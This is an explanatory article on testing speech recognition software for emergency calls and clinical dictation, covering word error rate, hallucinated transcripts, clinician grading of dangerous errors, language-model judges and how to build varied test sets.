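# Testing speech recognition on unfamiliar speech for emergency calls and clinical dictation

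## How speech recognition works and how its errors are counted

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded or live speech into text. It is used for captions, dictation and voice assistants, and emergency call centres and clinics have started to use it too. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) gives error rates from 2023 and 2024 of around 2% of words for audiobooks, 11% for phone calls between relatives and 25.5% for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. Systems have improved since, but unevenly. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial products on the same speaker. Their error rates were almost equal for quiet dictation, at 7.4% and 7.3%, but were 34.7% and 8.8% when the speaker whispered. Emergency calls and hurried telephone consultations differ greatly from audiobooks, and a single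 wrong word in them can change what somebody does next.

### From sound to text

The software first converts the long series of numbers from a microphone into a record of which frequencies are strong at each moment. Whisper, an OpenAI model included in many of the published tests, does this every 10 milliseconds, using a 25-millisecond window. It processes 30 seconds of audio at a time, which gives 3,000 frames, and its first layers reduce these to 1,500. A network called the encoder then turns the frames into vectors that represent the sounds.

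A second network, the decoder, writes the text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Jurafsky and Martin describe it as "essentially a conditional language model". The probability of each token depends on the audio, X, and also on the tokens already written:

p(y₁, …, yₙ | X) = p(y₁ | X) × p(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, X)

Relying on earlier text helps when a word is hard to hear. If a cough covers the last word of "she has high blood pressure", the words before it make "pressure" the likely choice, which is usually right.

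Other designs differ in how much they use the text already produced. In connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the model assigns a letter or a blank to every frame, independently of the letters around it, then merges repeats and deletes the blanks. Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey, *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, that such a model learns no language model of its own. A transducer adds a small network that takes the previous output into account. It can still transcribe while the person is speaking, so it is a common choice for live products. The newest systems feed the encoded audio into a large language model already trained on huge amounts of text.

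Besides the model, many products include a voice activity detector, a small program that decides whether a stretch of audio contains speech. When Mansoor and colleagues put Whisper behind a detector that discarded apparent silence, its error rate on whispered dictation rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. The detector had discarded words before they reached Whisper, so a test of the model alone would have missed the problem.

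### Fluent text that nobody said

If the sound drops out for two seconds, the decoder still computes a probability for every possible next token and picks the most likely one. Because the audio contains nothing useful, that choice depends mostly on the earlier words. The chosen token then helps determine the next one. The decoder can continue this way for a whole sentence that is grammatical and plausible but doesn't correspond to any speech in the audio.

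The result is usually called a hallucination, which *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) defines as fluent, coherent output "entirely disconnected from the input". A mishearing, by contrast, keeps some trace of the sound. *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (2025), a test of ASR for older Dutch adults, gives the example of "the sky" for "this guy". Some errors have features of both. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) classifies the change from "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" to "perhaps we should just go and see what happens" as a hallucination, although the output follows the sound for a few syllables before diverging from it.

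Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence for the mechanism in *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*. They built a recogniser around a small language model and examined its attention weights, which show how much each part of the input contributes to the next token. For ordinary words, the weight moved towards the audio in the deeper layers, but for invented words it stayed on the text in every layer, with almost none on the audio. With larger language models, the word error rate on clean audiobooks fell from 6.58% to 4.69%, while their hallucination measure rose from 8.69% to 12.76%. The hallucination figures are too high to fit the paper's own count of inserted words, so only the direction of the change deserves much confidence. The experiment covers one family of small models on read speech.

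But a system with a bigger language model does not always invent more words. Ginjala and colleagues blanked out 30% of the audio in a set of recordings. The smallest Whisper model they tested inserted 51,797 extra words, 86% of them in loops that repeated the same phrase. A CTC model with no language model produced phonetic garble and almost no loops. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which has a full language model as its decoder, inserted only 1,353 words. Ginjala and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how heavily each system compresses the audio before it reaches the decoder, but they acknowledge that differences in training data could also contribute.

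Silence, long pauses and cut-off speech can all lead to hallucinated text. Barański and colleagues gave Whisper large-v3 recordings that contained no speech, and it returned text for 40.3% of them, a result cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi, Mei and colleagues (2024) found invented content in about 1% of transcripts from an earlier period of Whisper, disproportionately for people whose speech has long gaps, a common symptom of the language disorder aphasia. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut English recordings off mid-sentence or mid-word, much as a dropped phone line cuts off a caller, and seven systems hallucinated on between 6.1% and 12.4% of the clips.

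### Word error rate and character error rate

To score a system, testers compare its output with a reference transcript, which a person has made from the same recording. A program lines the two texts up using the fewest possible edits and counts the substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I). With N as the number of words in the reference transcript, the word error rate (WER) is

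WER = 100% × (S + D + I) / N

The character error rate (CER) uses the same formula but counts characters instead of words. It suits languages such as Chinese, which is written without spaces between words.

WER tracks harm poorly because it counts word errors without regard to meaning. If a caller says "he is not breathing" and the software writes "he is now breathing", the WER is 25%, one substitution in four words. The CER is about 5%, one character in 19, counting spaces. In a 100-word call with no other errors, the WER would be 1%, even though the error reverses the most important fact in the call. If the software instead writes "he's not breathing", the meaning is intact. But unless the scoring adjusts for contractions, this counts as a substitution and a deletion, and the WER for the sentence is 50%.

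WER can also exceed 100%. Substitutions and deletions together can't exceed N, because each accounts for one word of the reference transcript, but there is no limit on insertions. The rate passes 100% exactly when the inserted words outnumber the correct ones. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from a family phone call in which "left the portable phone upstairs" became "love to portable form of stores". That is four substitutions and one insertion against five words, or 100%, even though "portable" is right. Hallucination can raise error rates much further. On cut-off Japanese speech, Tay and colleagues measured a CER of 224.4% for Qwen2-Audio.

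A blank transcript has a WER of exactly 100%, because every word counts as a deletion. An invented phrase also scores 100% if it has no correct words and is no longer than what was said. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) records a case where "ripped ocean jumper" was transcribed as "Thank you." A blank would have scored the same, but it would have shown the reader that something was missing. If nobody spoke, N is zero and WER is undefined, so testers have to count invented text on silent recordings separately.

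Two choices made before scoring can change the WER. One is normalisation, the clean-up that stops differences in style from counting as errors. Typical rules treat "he's" and "he is" as equal, delete "um" and "uh", and put numbers into one form. Without the number rule, "23" for a spoken "two three" counts as a mistake, and Atwany and colleagues found that this inflated the WER on air traffic control speech. The other is what the reference transcript should contain. Mansoor and colleagues made two transcripts for their English dictations, one with the words the speaker meant to send and one with the words spoken, including repeats and self-corrections. The two differed by 4.2% of the words, more than the gap between many competing products.

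An average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Mansoor and colleagues give the example of an eleven-sentence message with a WER of 9%. The errors could be spread across the whole message, or ten sentences could be perfect and the eleventh entirely lost.

### What makes speech unfamiliar to a model

Speech is out-of-distribution for a model when it differs systematically from the speech in that model's training data. The same test set can therefore be out-of-distribution for one model but not for another. Despite its name, the Bengali test set OOD-Speech may not be out-of-distribution for every model.

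Ginjala and colleagues tested Wav2Vec2-large and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B on the same recordings. On audiobooks, Wav2Vec2-large, whose developers tuned it on the audiobook collection LibriSpeech, had a WER of 1.79%, and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had 1.60%. On Fair-Speech, a set of about 26,000 short prompts that Americans read into mobile devices, the WER rose to 32.15% for Wav2Vec2-large but only to 4.73% for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B.

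A model can do well on kinds of speech it was not trained on, so Qwen's performance on Fair-Speech does not establish that Fair-Speech resembles its training data. Outsiders often cannot check what a model was trained on. OpenAI, for instance, has not released Whisper's training data. Atwany and colleagues chose test sets that their models had probably not seen, but acknowledge that some may have been in the training data. They used the models' internal representations to measure how far each set was from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, and found that hallucination rose with distance, with a correlation of 0.91. For most of these models, distance from LibriSpeech is only a stand-in for distance from the training data.

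Four kinds of difference, or shift, come up repeatedly in emergency and clinical work. Register here means the variety of language a situation calls for, including its vocabulary, formality and sentence forms. Prosody means pitch, loudness, rhythm, speed and pauses.

| Kind of shift | Emergency example | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Recording channel and noise | A mobile phone at the roadside, with traffic and a siren | A consultation picked up from across the room, with a monitor beeping |
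| Speaker | A young child calling about a parent | An older patient with a strong regional accent |
| Register | Half-sentences, street names and asides to someone else in the room | Drug names, doses and abbreviations in the clipped style of a note |
| Prosody | Screaming, or whispering to avoid being overheard | Very fast dictation, or a patient with aphasia who pauses for seconds |

The size of each effect depends on the system and the language. Tay and colleagues passed recordings through GSM, an old mobile phone format, and averaged the error rates of seven systems. The average rose from 19.9% to 22.9% on English conversation and from 19.5% to 47.6% on Korean conversation. Every system had an error rate of at least 18.2% on English-speaking children, but none exceeded 2.9% on English speakers over 50. On older Mandarin speakers, the same systems' error rates ranged from 18.6% to 52.6%.

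The cleanest comparison for prosody comes from recordings of 107 people who read the same text normally and in a whisper, so the speaker and the words stayed the same. When Mansoor and colleagues ran speech recognition systems on these recordings, four systems lost between 7% and 31% of the whispered words, and six others lost under 2%.

Register is harder to isolate, because conversations and read sentences usually come from different people and different microphones, and it also interacts with the other shifts. Tay and colleagues inserted three to five bursts of noise, each under half a second, between stretches of speech. The average WER rose from 4.1% to 6.7% on English sentences read aloud, and from 19.9% to 87.6% on English conversation. The separate effects of noise and register would add up to far less than 87.6%. People could still understand the speech in the benchmark, with human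 listeners making errors on 4.7% of it.

### Three uses of a transcript

When speech recognition is used live on an emergency call, the call-taker relies on the text within seconds, so the software has to choose words before the caller finishes the sentence. This favours transducers and CTC models, since a decoder like Whisper's needs a complete stretch of audio before it can start. The call-taker is also listening, and can ask again if they notice in time that the text doesn't match what they heard.

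In dictation, the clinician reads the text back within moments or minutes of speaking, before it goes into the record, and knows what it should say. But the transcript is the finished product, so any error the clinician misses stays in it for whoever treats the patient next.

An ambient scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note. A summarising model uses the transcript immediately to write the note, and the clinician, who may never look at the transcript, relies on the note after the consultation. *Beyond WER* (2026), which tests such scribes in noise, checks for transcripts in which "no fever" has become "fever". A summariser that receives "fever" can write a well-formed note containing the error, which the clinician then has to catch from memory of the conversation.

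## Deciding which transcription errors are dangerous and how to score them

WER counts every wrong word the same, however much harm it could do. To rank errors by harm, testers have to know which words matter, which depends on how the text will be used. So before they run any tests, they have to list the facts that decisions depend on in their own service. They need help from call-takers and clinicians, who know which facts they act on. The list has to be final before any results come in, because testers who have seen the results could easily leave out a favoured product's errors without meaning to.

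### Words that decide an emergency response

Ambulance call-takers in Western Australia follow a script that begins by asking for the address, a phone number, whether the patient is awake and whether they are breathing. If the patient is unconscious and not breathing normally, the call-taker should assume a cardiac arrest, send an ambulance at high priority and talk the caller through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR).

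Callers often don't give a clear yes or no when asked whether the patient is breathing. Perera, Riou and colleagues (2025), in *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?*, listened to 375 calls that this service had dispatched as cardiac arrests and sorted the callers' wording into 23 categories. Ambulance crews confirmed an arrest in 320 of the calls. They confirmed one in 86.8% of calls where the caller said the patient was not breathing and 76.8% where the caller was unsure. Thirty-two callers said the patient was breathing, but 22 of those patients were in arrest. Fifteen of the 32 callers also said, at some other point, that the patient was not breathing.

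These percentages show how misleading a plain "yes" can be without the words around it, but they cover only calls that call-takers had already dispatched as arrests, so they don't measure how often a given phrase means an arrest in general. The dispatch protocol lists "barely breathing" and breathing "just a little" as signs of arrest in an unconscious patient. If the software drops "barely" from "he's barely breathing", the transcript reads "he's breathing", and the error counts as only one deletion.

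Cardiac arrest is hard to recognise by phone because of agonal breathing, the gasps that often continue for some minutes after the heart has stopped. A literature review, *Telephone-assisted CPR*, cites a study in which dispatchers gave CPR instructions in over 92% of cases where the patient was not breathing at all, but in only 23% of those with agonal breathing. *Features of Emergency Medical System calls that facilitate or inhibit Emergency Medical Dispatcher recognition* (Kirby, Voss and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 32 studies and found that unclear or misread descriptions of breathing were a frequent reason for missing an arrest. In one of those studies, callers had contradicted themselves about consciousness in 54% of the unrecognised arrests. A transcript that keeps only one of two contradictory statements omits this warning sign.

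A short list of keywords won't cover all this. Tamminen, Lydén and colleagues (2020), in *Spontaneous trigger words associated with confirmed out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, analysed 80 Finnish calls, 51 of them true arrests. The word *korisee*, which they translate as "is wheezing" though it means something closer to a death rattle, came up in 33% of the true arrests and 17% of the false alarms. For the similar-looking *kuorsaa*, "is snoring", the pattern was reversed, at 2% and 21%. The sample was small, though, and the authors concluded that no word was associated with confirmed arrest. Kirby and colleagues' review cites this study as showing that "not breathing" is a significant trigger phrase, but the 95% confidence interval for its odds ratio ran from 0.72 to 50, which includes no effect. In one of the two arrests that the Finnish dispatchers missed, *korisee* was the only warning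 word the caller volunteered.

An emergency list should therefore be organised by meaning (breathing absent, abnormal or uncertain), with many wordings under each. Perera and colleagues' "laboured" category alone includes "struggling", "heavy" and "fighting for air".

Addresses need separate treatment, because the rest of the sentence rarely helps the software identify a place name. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) tested a version of Whisper on speech from men from Bradford and Leicester. Whisper transcribed "Leicester" correctly 8 times out of 13, and its errors included "less time" and "let's". It transcribed "Barnoldswick", a town in Lancashire, as "battles were considered".

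### Words that decide treatment

Lists of dangerous errors in clinical text usually start with drug, dose, unit, side of the body, negation and time. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026) reviews 32 studies of speech recognition in healthcare, which together report errors in most of these categories. Radiology reports confused left with right and had "one" where the radiologist had said "none". Commercial systems almost never got the heart drug metoprolol succinate right. Google's and Amazon's systems failed on over 90% of sounds like "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", and "uh-uh" may be a patient's whole answer when a doctor asks about chest pain. In one emergency department, 71% of dictated notes had an error and 15% had a critical one. Some of the studies are old and the products they tested have since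 changed, so the error rates matter less here than the kinds of word the systems got wrong.

Each specialty has its own additions. *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026), which concerns breast cancer team meetings, lists phrases for each case, such as "8 mm", "grade 1", "HER2 negative" and "right upper outer quadrant", and counts how many appear in the transcript. The list is built sensibly, but the matching rule is too loose because it accepts any phrase whose spelling is at least 80% similar. "Left upper outer quadrant" is about 85% similar to "right upper outer quadrant", so the rule would accept the wrong side of the body, and it would also accept "grade 3" for "grade 1".

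The hazard list also depends on who reads the transcript. Most clinicians prefer it without "um" and "er", but psychiatrists may want them, since hesitation can be a symptom. In *Evaluating ASR in a Clinical Context*, Hwang, Jordan and colleagues ran Whisper on interviews with 59 French psychiatric patients and found that it mostly left such words out. The average WER was 38% on the raw text, 25% after normalisation and 17% after a further filter removed 11 words that Whisper often dropped, including *oui* and *non*. Deleting "yes" and "no" before scoring makes a transcript look more accurate by hiding some of its most dangerous errors, so testers should check their clean-up rules against the hazard list.

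The table below is a starting point, with invented examples. "Critical" means the error could change an emergency response or a clinical decision. "Minor" means the record is wrong but the patient's care would probably be the same.

| Fact | Spoken | Transcribed | What could follow | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address | 15 Mill Lane | 50 Mill Lane | The crew goes to the wrong house | Critical |
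| Consciousness | She won't wake up | She woke up | The call-taker rules out an arrest | Critical |
| Breathing | He's barely breathing | He's breathing | CPR starts late or never | Critical |
| Drug | Hydroxyzine | Hydralazine | The patient gets a blood pressure drug in place of an antihistamine | Critical |
| Dose and unit | 50 micrograms | 50 milligrams | A thousandfold overdose | Critical |
| Side | Left knee | Right knee | The surgeon plans for the wrong knee | Critical |
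| Negation | No allergies | Allergies | The doctor withholds a drug that the patient needs | Critical |
| Time | Her speech went at two | Her speech went at ten | The stroke team misjudges whether a clot-dissolving drug is still safe | Critical |
| Detail | Itchy for five days | Itchy for four days | Nothing changes in the treatment | Minor |
| Filler | Um, yes, it hurts | Yes, it hurts | Nothing, outside psychiatry and similar fields | None |

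Graders should assume that nobody corrects the error, and record separately whether a reader would notice it. A call-taker will ask again if the transcript reads "Battles were considered", which is obviously not an address, but has no reason to question "50 Mill Lane", even if it is wrong.

### How clinicians graded 298 transcription errors

A hazard list is a set of guesses about what clinicians will find dangerous. For *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians, then checked whether existing scores matched their judgments. Most of the team work at Ufonia, a company whose automated agent, Dora, calls patients after cataract surgery.

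They used 21 real Dora calls and 21 mock consultations from PriMock57, a public set of general practice conversations in English. Google's Chirp transcribed the calls and Deepgram's Nova-3 transcribed the mock consultations. A language model then matched each thing the patient said with the corresponding piece of machine transcript. On 13 conversations that a person had matched by hand, its groupings were right 96.4% of the time. They discarded perfect transcripts and added some very bad ones from PriMock57, which left 298 pairs, 123 from the calls and 175 from the consultations. The average WER was 51%. Because the pairs were selected this way, they can help show which errors are dangerous but not how often dangerous errors happen.

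Two clinicians read each pair along with the few turns of conversation before it. They had to decide whether someone who saw only the machine's version would have understood the patient's condition differently. A 0 meant no change, a 1 meant a change with minimal clinical impact, and a 2 meant a change with significant clinical impact. They agreed on 79% of the pairs, mostly splitting over whether an error was a 0 or a 1. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck, was 0.54:

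κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Most pairs were graded 0, so two people grading at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 54% of the time. A kappa of 0.54 means that the clinicians' agreement was a little over halfway from that chance level to perfect agreement. They then met and resolved their differences to produce a final set of grades.

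Ellis and colleagues compared 28 automatic scores with those grades, after dropping 20 pairs that differed only in fillers. They used Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings match and is 0 when they are unrelated. For WER, tau was 0.21. Scores that count shared runs of words did about as badly, and one of them, BLEU-4, had the lowest tau, at 0.13. The highest, 0.42, came from a small language model trained to decide whether one sentence implies another, which is still far too weak a match to identify individual dangerous errors.

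One pair of examples from the paper shows how this happens. A patient with shallow breathing and swollen lips, asked whether their throat was closing up, said "Not throat, but I can, yeah, I can definitely feel something in the lips" (slightly shortened). The software wrote "not so" for "not throat". A closing throat can be fatal, and the transcript no longer rules it out, so the clinicians gave the error a 2. Its WER was only 12%. In another consultation, the answer to a question about nausea, "been feeling fine actually", became "it's sitting fine actually". The clinicians gave that error a 0, though its WER was 33%. The transcript with the throat error scored better on all 28 metrics. The authors picked this pair to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

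Both clinicians who graded the errors were ophthalmologists, so their grades suit the cataract calls better than the general practice consultations. Each set of conversations went through only one recogniser, so differences between the sets could come from either the setting or the software. The grading instructions also treat address errors as having no clinical impact. That makes sense for a follow-up call about an eye, but an ambulance service would have to rewrite the scale before using it.

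### Using a language model as the judge

Clinicians can't grade every error in thousands of calls, so Ellis and colleagues tried to automate the grading. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, the correct and machine-made transcripts of each exchange and asked it for a grade with reasons. An optimisation program called GEPA wrote the instructions by having the model grade training examples, showing the model its mistakes, collecting improved instructions and keeping the best ones. The scoring penalised the model most for grading a significant error as harmless. The team used 218 pairs of transcripts for training and 30 for choosing between versions of the instructions, and held back 50 for the final test.

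On those 50, the judge matched the final grade 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.816. The two clinicians' original grades had matched it 94% and 80% of the time. The paper calls the judge's performance human-comparable. However, the clinicians had decided the final grades through discussion, so their match rates are not an independent measure of human skill.

Fifty examples is also very few. The 95% confidence interval runs from 82% to 96% for accuracy and from 0.649 to 0.933 for kappa. How many significant errors the judge catches matters more for safety, and the test contained few of them. The paper's scores for each grade fit only one breakdown of the 50 pairs: 31 with no impact, 6 with minimal impact and 13 with significant impact. The judge gave the top grade to 11 of those 13. The exact 95% interval for that rate is 55% to 98%, so the judge could be missing almost half of the significant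 errors or hardly any. Even if a judge caught every significant error, the test would need to include about 36 of them before the lower end of the interval reached 90%.

It is also unclear how well the result would carry over to other data. The paper doesn't mention keeping whole calls together when it split the pairs for training and testing, so the judge may have been trained on other parts of the conversations it was tested on. The judge's kappa averaged 0.790 over five runs. Ten other models scored between 0.138 and 0.645 with the same instructions, although GEPA had tuned those instructions for Gemini. The instructions also need a clinician's review. They class a change from "once a day" to "twice a day" as minor, which is wrong if the patient is talking about a tablet.

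Language-model judges have done less well elsewhere. Atwany and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to decide whether a transcript contained a hallucination. It agreed with a human annotator 60% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 71% of the time. GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 agreed with each other 78% of the time, more than either did with the human, so a second model is a poor check on the first. The comparison also left out every transcript with a WER of 60% or less, even though hallucinations in otherwise good transcripts most need catching. A different paper titled *Beyond WER*, about accented conversation, compared 18 models at sorting errors into six types on 210 examples. The best model was right 83.8% of the time. The paper used it only to diagnose problems, and the main results do not depend on it.

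Some of the instability is avoidable. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) uses a yes-or-no question about whether the meaning survives, swaps the order of the two texts and combines the results of several rounds. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) looks for repeated runs and for tests of whether a judge is biased by length, style or position, or towards text from its own model family. These checks make a judge more consistent, but only a comparison with enough human grades can show whether its judgements are right.

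### What the other scores miss

Counting errors on medical terms alone is an obvious alternative. *Text-Only Domain Adaptation for Low-Resource Medical ASR* (2026), which deals with Hausa, a West African language, defines a medical term error rate (MTER):

MTER = medical terms in the reference transcript that the software missed / all medical terms in the reference transcript

If a transcript adds a drug that nobody mentioned, MTER doesn't change, because its formula starts from what people said. The paper warns against using MTER without WER and CER.

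*MedWER* (Behling, 2026) does count inserted terms. It is a free tool that deletes everything except medical terms from both transcripts and computes WER on what remains. Its list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury is fixed, so two laboratories with the same transcripts will get the same answer. It treats a phrase as one unit, so transcribing "insulin glargine" as "insulin lispro" earns no credit for "insulin".

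Such a score covers little of a consultation, since Behling found that only 2.70% of the words in PriMock57 were on the list. The list leaves out "no", "left" and doses on their own, so "no chest pain" can become "chest pain", or 10 mg become 100 mg, without changing the score. It is also missing some medical terms. It contained 79% of the generic drug names in a Canadian province's dispensing data, after Behling removed truncated and abbreviated entries, and it has no separate vocabulary for laboratory tests or bacteria. Testers can add a negation score to catch some of the errors that the list misses. The noise test of ambient scribes in *Beyond WER* uses the percentage of conversations in which at least one clinical fact has switched between present and absent, so a conversation with five reversals counts the same as a conversation with one.

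Semantic similarity scores use a model to convert each text into a long list of numbers, then measure how close the two lists are. This is a good way to avoid penalizing harmless rewording. But changing one word in a long sentence also leaves most of the numbers the same. BERTScore, a common semantic similarity score, gave the "not throat" transcript 0.97 out of 1.

In *SITAR*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to score transcription errors automatically by their consequences, such as when "depart at fifteen" becomes "depart at fifty". They had large language models sort errors by whether the situation stays the same, the listener's understanding changes, or the outcome changes, and then trained a small model to reproduce the results. The small model takes little compute and always gives the same score for the same text. It ranked pairs of transcripts in the same order as the human-based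 labels 84% of the time, though the team had chosen the test sentences partly by looking at the model's predictions. Its scores for errors that change understanding overlap a good deal with its scores for errors that change the outcome, and this distinction matters most for safety. The test sentences came from areas such as finance, sport and customer service, with no clinical category.

For invented text, Atwany and colleagues define the hallucination error rate (HER):

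HER = recordings whose transcript contains a hallucination / all recordings tested

Measuring hallucinations separately from word error rate (WER) can change the ranking of systems. On PriMock57, HuBERT had a WER of 32.2% and a hallucination error rate (HER) of 12.0%. Qwen2-Audio had a lower WER, 25.5%, but a higher HER, 22.8%. Someone choosing by WER would have picked the system that hallucinated in almost twice as many clips. HER doesn't account for how long or harmful a hallucination is, so an invented "thank you" counts the same as an invented diagnosis. It also depends on how testers cut up the audio, since a ten-minute recording has more chances to contain a hallucination than a ten-second one. HER figures are therefore comparable only for clips of similar length, graded in the same way.

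The most detailed method is to have linguists read the errors. Harrington and colleagues did this for five minutes of speech from each of 13 young British men, recorded in a quiet room. They found 1,341 errors, of which 59% were substitutions, 37% deletions and 4% insertions. Among the substitutions, 88.5% lost the original meaning. The more worrying ones, 26.5% of all substitutions, lost the meaning but still made sense and sounded like what the speaker had said, as when "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". A person checking the transcript would have little reason to question these errors, and there were around 210 of them in 65 minutes, or about three a minute.

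Harrington and colleagues note that losing the meaning is not always harmful. They judged loss of meaning only for substitutions, so their analysis would miss a deleted "barely" or "no". The deletions they found included an eleven-second stretch of about 50 words. The method is slow and depends on the linguists' judgement, so it suits a sample of errors better than a whole test set. Its main advantage is that it can reveal dangers nobody had thought to put on the list.

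### Which scores to report

No single score covers all of this, but a fairly small set does:

1. For each fact on the hazard list, the percentage of spoken instances that the transcript gets wrong, and the number of invented ones per 100 calls or notes. Addresses, negations and doses need separate figures, because a pooled rate mostly reflects whichever is most common.
2. The percentage of calls or notes with at least one critical error. Two people who do the job should grade the errors independently, and the testers should publish how often they agreed.
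3. HER, with the length of the clips, plus a count of invented text on recordings without speech.
4. WER, with substitutions, deletions and insertions shown separately.

A language-model judge can help with the second item by sorting errors so that people see the worst ones first. Before relying on it, testers should compare its grades with human grades from their own service and report what share of the critical errors it caught. People should also grade a random sample of the errors it labeled harmless, because that is the only way to find what it misses. This sample is also good for linguistic analysis, and testers should add anything dangerous they find to the hazard list for the next test.

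WER stays in the set even though it tracks harm poorly. It is quick to compute, requires no model, and allows comparison with almost every published test. It also covers words that nobody thought to list, which mattered in Behling's results for MedASR, a model built for medical dictation. On the doctors' side of the PriMock57 consultations, MedASR's error rate on medical terms was 24.5%, about the same as the 23.4% for a small general-purpose Whisper model. Its overall WER was 42.8%, against 19.1% for Whisper. A hospital that looked only at medical terms would have rated the two models about equal and missed how badly MedASR handled ordinary words, such as those doctors use to ask which leg hurts and since when.

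## Building a test set from many real speech sources

All of these scores need recordings with accurate reference transcripts. A service that tests software on audiobooks learns little about how well the software will transcribe its calls, and a test set with only one kind of recording can't reveal failures on other kinds. Testers therefore combine recordings from several sources, such as telemedicine calls, parliament sessions and audiobooks.

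Rakib, Dip and colleagues (2023) describe how they built *OOD-Speech*, a Bengali test set, in enough detail for others to copy the procedure and check the numbers. For training, they collected 1,129 hours of short sentences that volunteers read aloud on Mozilla's Common Voice website, plus 49 hours for validation. The sentences came from Wikipedia and from other volunteers, and 22,645 people in India and Bangladesh took part. For testing, they gathered 13.19 hours of speech from 17 sources, including sermons, television drama, parliament and telemedicine calls. The paper's abstract gives 23.03 hours of test speech from 17 sources, but 9.84 of those hours are more crowdsourced read speech.

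### Choosing the sources

The best source is the service's own calls or consultations. Other sources are worth adding if they share some of the same difficulties or contain kinds of speech the service may have to handle later.

Rakib and colleagues wanted sources that differed in speed, noise, dialect, tone of voice and language mixing. Preachers vary their pitch widely and use Arabic, Farsi and Urdu words. Members of parliament read fast in a monotone while others interrupt or thump the tables. In the telemedicine calls, patients and doctors talk over weak mobile connections and often mention drug names. Illness may also change the patient's voice.

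Cartoons make up 15% of the 13.19 hours and telemedicine under 6%, so a pooled error rate would mostly reflect speech that clinics don't handle. Testers should report the error rate for each source separately, and weight the sources only when estimating the failure rate of a particular service.

Each source also needs variety within it. Rakib and colleagues took only a few videos from any one channel, because a channel tends to feature the same people in the same room. *RO-N3WS* (Diaconu, Vînaga and Alexe, 2026), a Romanian test set, took all 2,475 of its audiobook clips from one Agatha Christie novel, so its error rate for audiobooks applies only to that recording. An ambulance service can avoid this by limiting the number of calls per call-taker and by sampling across districts, seasons and times of day. District can matter a lot, since average speaking rates ranged from 119 to 149 words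 a minute among eight Bangladeshi districts in *RegSpeech12* (2025), a collection of spontaneous dialect speech.

### Obtaining recordings lawfully

Rakib and colleagues got their recordings in three ways. A Bangladeshi government agency, a2i, gave them anonymised phone conversations about primary healthcare. Volunteers recorded slang and profanity themselves and sent it in anonymously. For the other 15 sources, the team searched YouTube with 112 queries and 22 channel links, which produced 2,768 videos to check by hand.

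Making a video public doesn't give testers the right to copy or redistribute it. For *Bengali-Loop*, a set of long recordings that are mostly television drama, Tabib, Rifti and colleagues (2026) release only transcripts, file lists and scripts where they can't redistribute the audio. They also give rights holders a way to request removal. But videos disappear from the web, so later testers may not be able to rebuild exactly the same set.

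Privacy is separate from copyright. Mozilla Common Voice (2025) released a set of spontaneous test speech under a licence that waives copyright, but users must still agree not to re-host the recordings or try to identify the speakers. Emergency callers and patients did not volunteer for a test, so a service needs a legal basis for reusing their calls. The safest arrangement is usually to run the software inside the service's own secure systems and release only the scores.

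Anonymising recordings by bleeping out names and addresses prevents a test from measuring errors on addresses, which matter most to an ambulance service. Removing them only from the transcript is no better, because software that correctly recognises a name still audible in the recording will be penalised for inserting a word. *DocTalkBN* (Saha, Naznin and colleagues, 2026) used a program to strip names and places from the transcripts of 558 hours of televised Bengali telemedicine. This suits its purpose of testing language models on medical text, but the transcripts would penalise speech recognition software in this way if the names are still audible. A service should therefore test address recognition on unedited audio that never leaves its systems.

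### Cutting clips without losing the hardest speech

In OOD-Speech, annotators picked clips of 5 to 30 seconds. Each clip had to form a complete sentence, and annotators could take no more than two or three from one recording. If they kept to that limit for telemedicine, its 275 clips come from at least 92 calls.

Annotators were told to choose passages at random, but people who choose by ear tend to avoid passages they can't make out. The complete-sentence rule also excludes the broken-off phrases that are common in emergency calls.

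Diaconu and colleagues removed much more, keeping only 105 of 207 hours of television news after discarding clips with overlapping speech, music, disfluencies or foreign languages. Some of the discarded clips were repeated promotional material, which a test doesn't need. But the team also discarded clips on which Whisper had hallucinated and then tested Whisper on the rest, so its error rate on this set leaves out some of its worst failures. They say they prepared the films and podcasts in the same way, yet they blame overlapping dialogue for the high error rates on films and value podcasts for their hesitations. It's therefore unclear how much difficult speech remained after the cleaning.

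The remedy is to have a program choose the start times before anyone listens, and to keep every clip it picks. If testers have to exclude a clip, they should log the reason and publish the number of exclusions. When a transcriber can't understand a passage, they should mark it as unintelligible and keep the clip. Nobody can score the words in that passage, but a grader can still record whether the software replaced them with fluent but dangerous text.

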